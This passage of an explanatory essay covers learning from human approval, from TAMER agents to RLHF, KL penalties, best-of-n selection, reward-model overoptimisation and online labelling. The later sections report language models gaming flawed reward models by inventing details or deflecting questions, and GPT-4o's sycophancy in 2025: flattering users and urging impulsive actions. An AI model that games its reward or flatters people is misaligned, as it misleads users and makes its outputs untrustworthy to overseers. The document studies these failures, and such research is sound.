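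In one of the methods that failed in 2010, Knox and Stone rated each state by the highest approval available in it and rewarded the agent for moving to states with a higher rating. This had hardly any effect. They infer that approval mostly indicates which action is better within a state, and gives little information about which states are better to be in. This matches the assumption behind greedy, myopic choice, although the trainers may have adapted their feedback to an agent that chooses that way.

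With the methods that worked, the agents generally ended up performing better than Sarsa(λ) alone did after twice as many episodes (1,000). This suggests that the approval models helped them find behaviour that their own exploration had missed. The agents also outperformed the approval models that had guided them, including the best trainer's, so learning from reward corrected what the trainers had overlooked.

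#### Training while the agent learns by itself

In these comparisons, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from the reward. The 2012 study also let her step in at any time. This requires a rule for how much her approval should count at each moment, and Knox and Stone made it depend on how recently she had trained the agent in similar situations. The agent keeps a trace eᵢ between 0 and 1 for each feature. The trace rises while she is training and the feature is active, and decays while she isn't training. With feature values fᵢ, the weight of her approval is

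β = c × Σ eᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ,

where c is a constant. In a situation much like those she has just been dealing with, the fraction may be 0.9 and her view counts almost fully. In a distant part of the task, it may be 0.05, and the agent relies on what it has learned from the reward.

One of the researchers trained every agent, for about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. Both action biasing and control sharing did better than Sarsa(λ) alone. In cart pole, even the weakest result was almost twice the reward Sarsa(λ) received. Each condition had only three runs, too few for a significance test, and the trainer knew the algorithm. Training from the start gave the highest total reward, but when an agent had already practised alone for 20 or 25 episodes, correcting it worked at least as well as starting again in all four comparisons.

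### Effort, risk and the need for a simulator

Which of these methods is worth using depends on what mistakes cost and on how much the trainer can do.

| Method | Work for the trainer | Risk during training | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deviation | rating many pointless actions | high, as any action may come up | needed if a single bad action can do damage |
| Optimistic starting values | rating nearly everything once or more | high, mostly at the start | needed if a single bad action can do damage |
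| Uncertainty bonus | rating unfamiliar actions | moderate, as unfamiliar actions may be harmful | advisable for dangerous tasks |
| Questions | answering them, with interruptions | low | not needed, but the agent must be able to depict the action |
| Graph of performance | none required, though people trained for longer | same as for a greedy agent | not needed |
| Naming a better action | knowing it and entering it | low | not needed |
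| Demonstration | performing the task once | low if she is competent | not needed |
| Reward of the task | little after the first training | high, over hundreds of episodes | needed in most physical tasks |

Greedy choice doesn't make training safe, because the agent still learns by making mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that these mistakes could be dangerous or expensive for a robot that is learning to drive. A demonstration prevents many of the early ones, but it requires a trainer who can drive, a requirement that learning from approval was supposed to remove.

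What can help also depends on why the agent is stuck. If the trainer knows a better action but hasn't bothered to teach it, a question or a graph of past performance may prompt her to do so, at little risk. If the model underrates a good action because it resembles a bad one, a single question about that action can reveal the error. If the trainer doesn't know the better action exists, she can't name or demonstrate it, so the agent has to try it.

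Even then, trying a non-greedy action helps only if the agent gets feedback that the result is better. In Tetris, a trainer may see at once that an unexpected placement has worked. If the benefit appears only hundreds of moves later, she may punish the placement as a mistake, and the agent will stop making it. An agent that also receives the task's reward can still learn that the placement is good, but it needs many more trials, and somebody has to write the reward function.

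## Maximising learned approval in language models

Companies that build language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train them for human approval. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training then makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model corresponds to Ĥ, the language model is the policy, the prompt x is the state, and the whole response y is a single action.

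The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). It usually predicts a rater's choice from the difference between two of these numbers, using the same formula as for pairs of clips. The choices therefore leave a constant undetermined here too, but this is harmless because a language model that writes one response and stops can't collect extra reward by repeating a loop. With one action per task, the discount factor has no effect, so any foresight has to come from the raters' judgments.

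A language model trained to maximise learned approval gets few of the punishments that push a TAMER agent away from bad actions. In the simplest form of RLHF, raters judge responses from the initial language model, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. The developers then train the language model against the reward model, and nobody rates the responses it produces during this training.

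The main danger with a live trainer is that the agent never tries an action it has underrated. When the reward model is fixed instead, overrated responses do lasting harm because they stay overrated and training makes them more common.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the model before this stage of training. For each prompt, they try to maximise

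J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average is over responses from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is 0 when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference model seldom writes.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

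π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof in Hong, Wang and colleagues' *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) rests on an identity. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for r gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

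J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive. The second term is 0 only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Training can only approximate π*, because nobody can list every possible response to compute Z.

A smaller β makes this policy greedier. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, the difference multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 1.1 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. As β approaches 0, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward among those with nonzero probability under the reference model.

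In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reward model is wrong about a rare response. The reference model gives each of two answers with probability 0.49 and a third with probability 0.02. The true acceptability of the three answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

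| β | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.1 the training helps, because the reward model ranks the first two answers correctly and the policy still gives the third too rarely to matter much. At β = 0.01 the policy is practically greedy and gives the worst answer nearly every time, although its mean reward is the highest in the table.

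### Choosing the best of several responses

Developers can also maximise predicted approval without changing the language model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses and the developers greedily keep the one with the highest predicted reward. The standard formula for the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 60,000.

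Choosing the response with the highest predicted score favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality X of a response and the reward model's error Z are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predicted score X + Z then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest predicted score among 16 responses averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

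Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the true quality to expect behind a predicted score s. In this example, where both means are 0, it is

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Quality and prediction error have equal variance, so on average half of the winning score reflects true quality. The chosen response scores 2.50 on average, and its average quality is 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the predictions were perfect. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the average winning score would rise to 3.95, but the average quality would fall to 0.79. A less accurate reward model would therefore lead to a worse response with a higher predicted score.

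When the errors are normally distributed, a larger n still improves the chosen response. Errors with heavier tails can remove this gain entirely. If the errors have a Cauchy distribution, for example, about one in 300 exceeds 100. Among 1,000 responses, the largest error is typically in the hundreds, and its lead over the next largest is usually far larger than any difference in quality. The choice then depends almost entirely on the error, so the average quality of the chosen response is close to 0, the average for a response picked at random.

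Errors that are independent of quality can cancel the gain, but they can't make the chosen response worse than average. The chosen response is worse than average when the reward model tends to overrate bad responses, as it did with the third answer.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

The lower rows of the table show overoptimisation, in which predicted reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured it in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

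The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that depend on the reward model and its data, it followed

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They point out that normally distributed errors independent of quality cannot fully explain the fall after the peak.

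Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. In their experiments, the penalty limited the damage only by limiting how far the model moved, as in the three-answer example.

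Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the language model directly on the comparisons. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

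#### How much the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

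σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term sets a limit at about the quality of the best suitable response that anyone has compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

This limit rises very slowly. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let K grow with the logarithm of pM, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

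The dependence on M was tested with a reward model of 70 billion parameters supplying the labels and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion as the predictors. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain followed √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. With random errors in a third of the labels, R² was 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest reward model, the data were consistent with either √(log M) or log M, but clearly not with growth in proportion to M. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards, so it does not establish what adaptive labelling could achieve.

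#### What the language models learn to do

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in predicted reward did not reflect a gain in true quality. The share was 41% to 66% across three families of language models, while the gold score levelled off. The half lost in the best-of-16 example is within this range, though that doesn't show that real errors are normally distributed.

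Researchers compared reward models that were equally accurate but had different biases, and none of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and language models trained against it invented details about things that don't exist in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and language models trained against it deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. A reward model's accuracy therefore doesn't predict what a language model will learn from the reward model's errors.

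The bias can be arbitrary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes using the language model's internal states to keep adapting the reward model during training.

All of these gold-score experiments used another model in place of human raters. This makes true quality easy to measure, but human raters may have biases that a reward model doesn't share.

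### Labelling the current model's responses

In the best-of-16 example, the reward model predicted 2.5 for the chosen response, but a rater who could judge quality exactly would on average have reported 1.25, so a single label on that response would have exposed the error. To get such labels, developers can repeatedly collect comparisons of the language model's current responses and use them to update the reward model. This restores some of the correction that a TAMER trainer provides. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), this repeated form of RLHF has proved effective in real systems such as Claude and the LLaMA models.

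The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each further round helped less.

Wang, Du and colleagues found a similar benefit in frequent checks when they tested audits that could fine a language model. With the expected fine held constant, frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. Random audits were as efficient, per audit, as targeted ones. A trainer who watches continuously and presses a key for each small fault is doing something close to frequent mild auditing.

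The most detailed comparison is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model in four ways.

| Method | Pairs for labelling | Updates to the models |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | from the starting model | after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | from the latest model | retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
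| Online | two random responses out of 16 from the current model | after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | the pair out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | after every 64 labels |

The offline method improved with more labels, but the other three did much better with the same number. The information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the offline method's performance with 200,000. Extrapolating far beyond their data, Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels with this method would match a billion offline ones.

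Fresh labels did not make training stable by themselves. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent this, Asghari and colleagues changed the signal that trains the language model. For a response y compared with an alternative y′, the signal was

P(y preferred to y′) − ½ + ε,

where P is the probability that the reward model predicts and ε is a small positive number. Lowering the learning rate also delayed the collapse, but gave worse results.

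This experiment used simulated choices instead of human labels. The simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, also judged the final responses. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a language model can learn to satisfy a given rater, but it would not reveal a fault that the rater overlooks.

### Whether to seek out uncertain responses

Fresh labels correct overrated responses because the language model writes those often, but they help less with good responses that it almost never writes. In ordinary online RLHF, exploration comes only from randomness in the model's choice of words. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough.

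*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds deliberate exploration to an online version of DPO. The method gives the language model a bonus for responses whose value is uncertain, so that raters see more novel ones. The paper describes it as the first practical method of its kind with a proof that it needs few samples for a broad class of models. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the bounds guaranteed for such methods still grow exponentially with certain parameters, which may make the exploration inefficient. It proposes another scheme.

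A later paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), bases the exploration bonus on how uncertain the difference between two responses' rewards is, given the comparisons collected so far. It uses the difference because a rater's choice depends only on that. If two responses are both unfamiliar but almost identical, comparing them gives the reward model very little information.

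Asghari and colleagues' information-directed method follows the same idea. It trains 100 small networks on top of the reward model and picks the pair of responses on which the networks' predicted choices vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Some of the same researchers had already found, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), that using uncertainty to choose queries leads to high performance with far fewer labels.

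As with unfamiliar boards in Tetris, an unfamiliar response may be a bad one. The information-directed method reduces this problem by choosing only among responses that the current model generates, but this also keeps it from finding good responses that the model is very unlikely to generate.

#### The case for greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that an agent needs no bonus. By greedy sampling they mean drawing a response from

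π̂(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β),

where r̂ is the current estimate of the reward. Their agent is greedy in that it uses the estimate as it stands, without adding anything for uncertainty. It doesn't always take the action with the highest estimate, as TAMER does.

In each round, the agent receives a prompt and draws one response from π̂ and another from the reference model. A rater chooses between them, and the agent refits r̂ to all the choices so far. Wu and colleagues prove that the regret after T rounds grows only with log T. The proof makes these assumptions:

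- The prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each task consists of a single response.
- True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and raters choose according to them by the same formula as for pairs of clips. (A second version of the theorem drops the rewards and allows any fixed pattern of preferences.)
- The agent starts with a finite set of candidate reward functions, and the true one is among them.

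The result depends on the KL term. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy π̂ gives every response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. At β = 1, a response therefore keeps at least 37% of its original probability, however badly the agent underrates it. The agent keeps trying the underrated response and eventually corrects its estimate from the labels. The greedy bandit agent had no such minimum probability, so it abandoned the better arm after one unlucky trial.

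Half of the responses also come directly from the reference model, so the agent keeps exploring regardless of what it has learned. Sampling from the reference model is not essential, since Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a similar result for direct ratings with an agent that samples only from its own policy.

The floor drops quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, a response may keep as little as 1/22,000 of its original probability, and the regret bound grows accordingly. Wang, Hong and Wang compare the two approaches. Apart from constants and a factor that both bounds share, the regret is at most

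greedy sampling: e^(2/β) × log T

uncertainty bonus: d,

where d, the eluder dimension, measures how long an agent can keep meeting cases that its earlier data did not settle. For T = 5,000, the greedy bound is about 63 at β = 1 and about 4 billion at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and a bonus has the better one when it is weak. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove which method does better in a particular case.

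Wang, Hong and Wang's simulation agreed with the bounds. It used three contexts, three actions and values of β between 2 and 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with a bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was weak, greedy sampling could keep choosing inferior actions, and the method with a bonus did better. Ji, Zhao and colleagues' *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that under a weak penalty even the best algorithm can't avoid regret that grows roughly with √T, as in an ordinary bandit.

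The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues' theorem describes how regret grows over many rounds, but a developer who pays for labels also cares about constant factors. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, with six actions and β = 1, greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than exploration with a bonus. Asghari and colleagues' results suggest that choosing informative pairs saves labels in practice. However, their tenfold saving is relative to the offline method, so it includes the benefit of fresh labels as well as that of choosing the pairs. Their training penalises distance from a moving average of recent versions of the model rather than from a fixed reference, so Wu and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply.

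#### What the theorem leaves out

Regret in these theorems is the shortfall in J, which includes the KL penalty. An agent with low regret is close to π*, and when the penalty is strong, π* is close to the reference model. If the reference model almost never writes the best response, a greedy agent can satisfy the theorem and still almost never write it.

The guarantee also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, so it doesn't apply to a reward model that can't represent what raters want. The theorem doesn't cover conversations with several turns, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

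The theorem also doesn't cover systematic rater error, because its "true" reward is whatever explains the raters' choices. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, an agent with low regret learns to give confident wrong answers, and an uncertainty bonus would only help it learn this from fewer labels.

### When people approve of the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring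 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

During training, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, alongside changes to the use of memory and newer data. It believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

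More feedback of the same kind would probably not have prevented the release. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

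These users were rating the model's current behaviour, as a TAMER trainer does, so the feedback was up to date. The failure fits Knox and Stone's distinction between what an agent maximises and what its trainers want it to do. Even a reward model that predicted the thumbs-up ratings perfectly could have made the language model more sycophantic.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. TAMER and MONA both rely on a person who considers the consequences of each action, but someone who clicks a button after reading a pleasant reply may not have considered the effect of a month of such replies. OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed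 to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.
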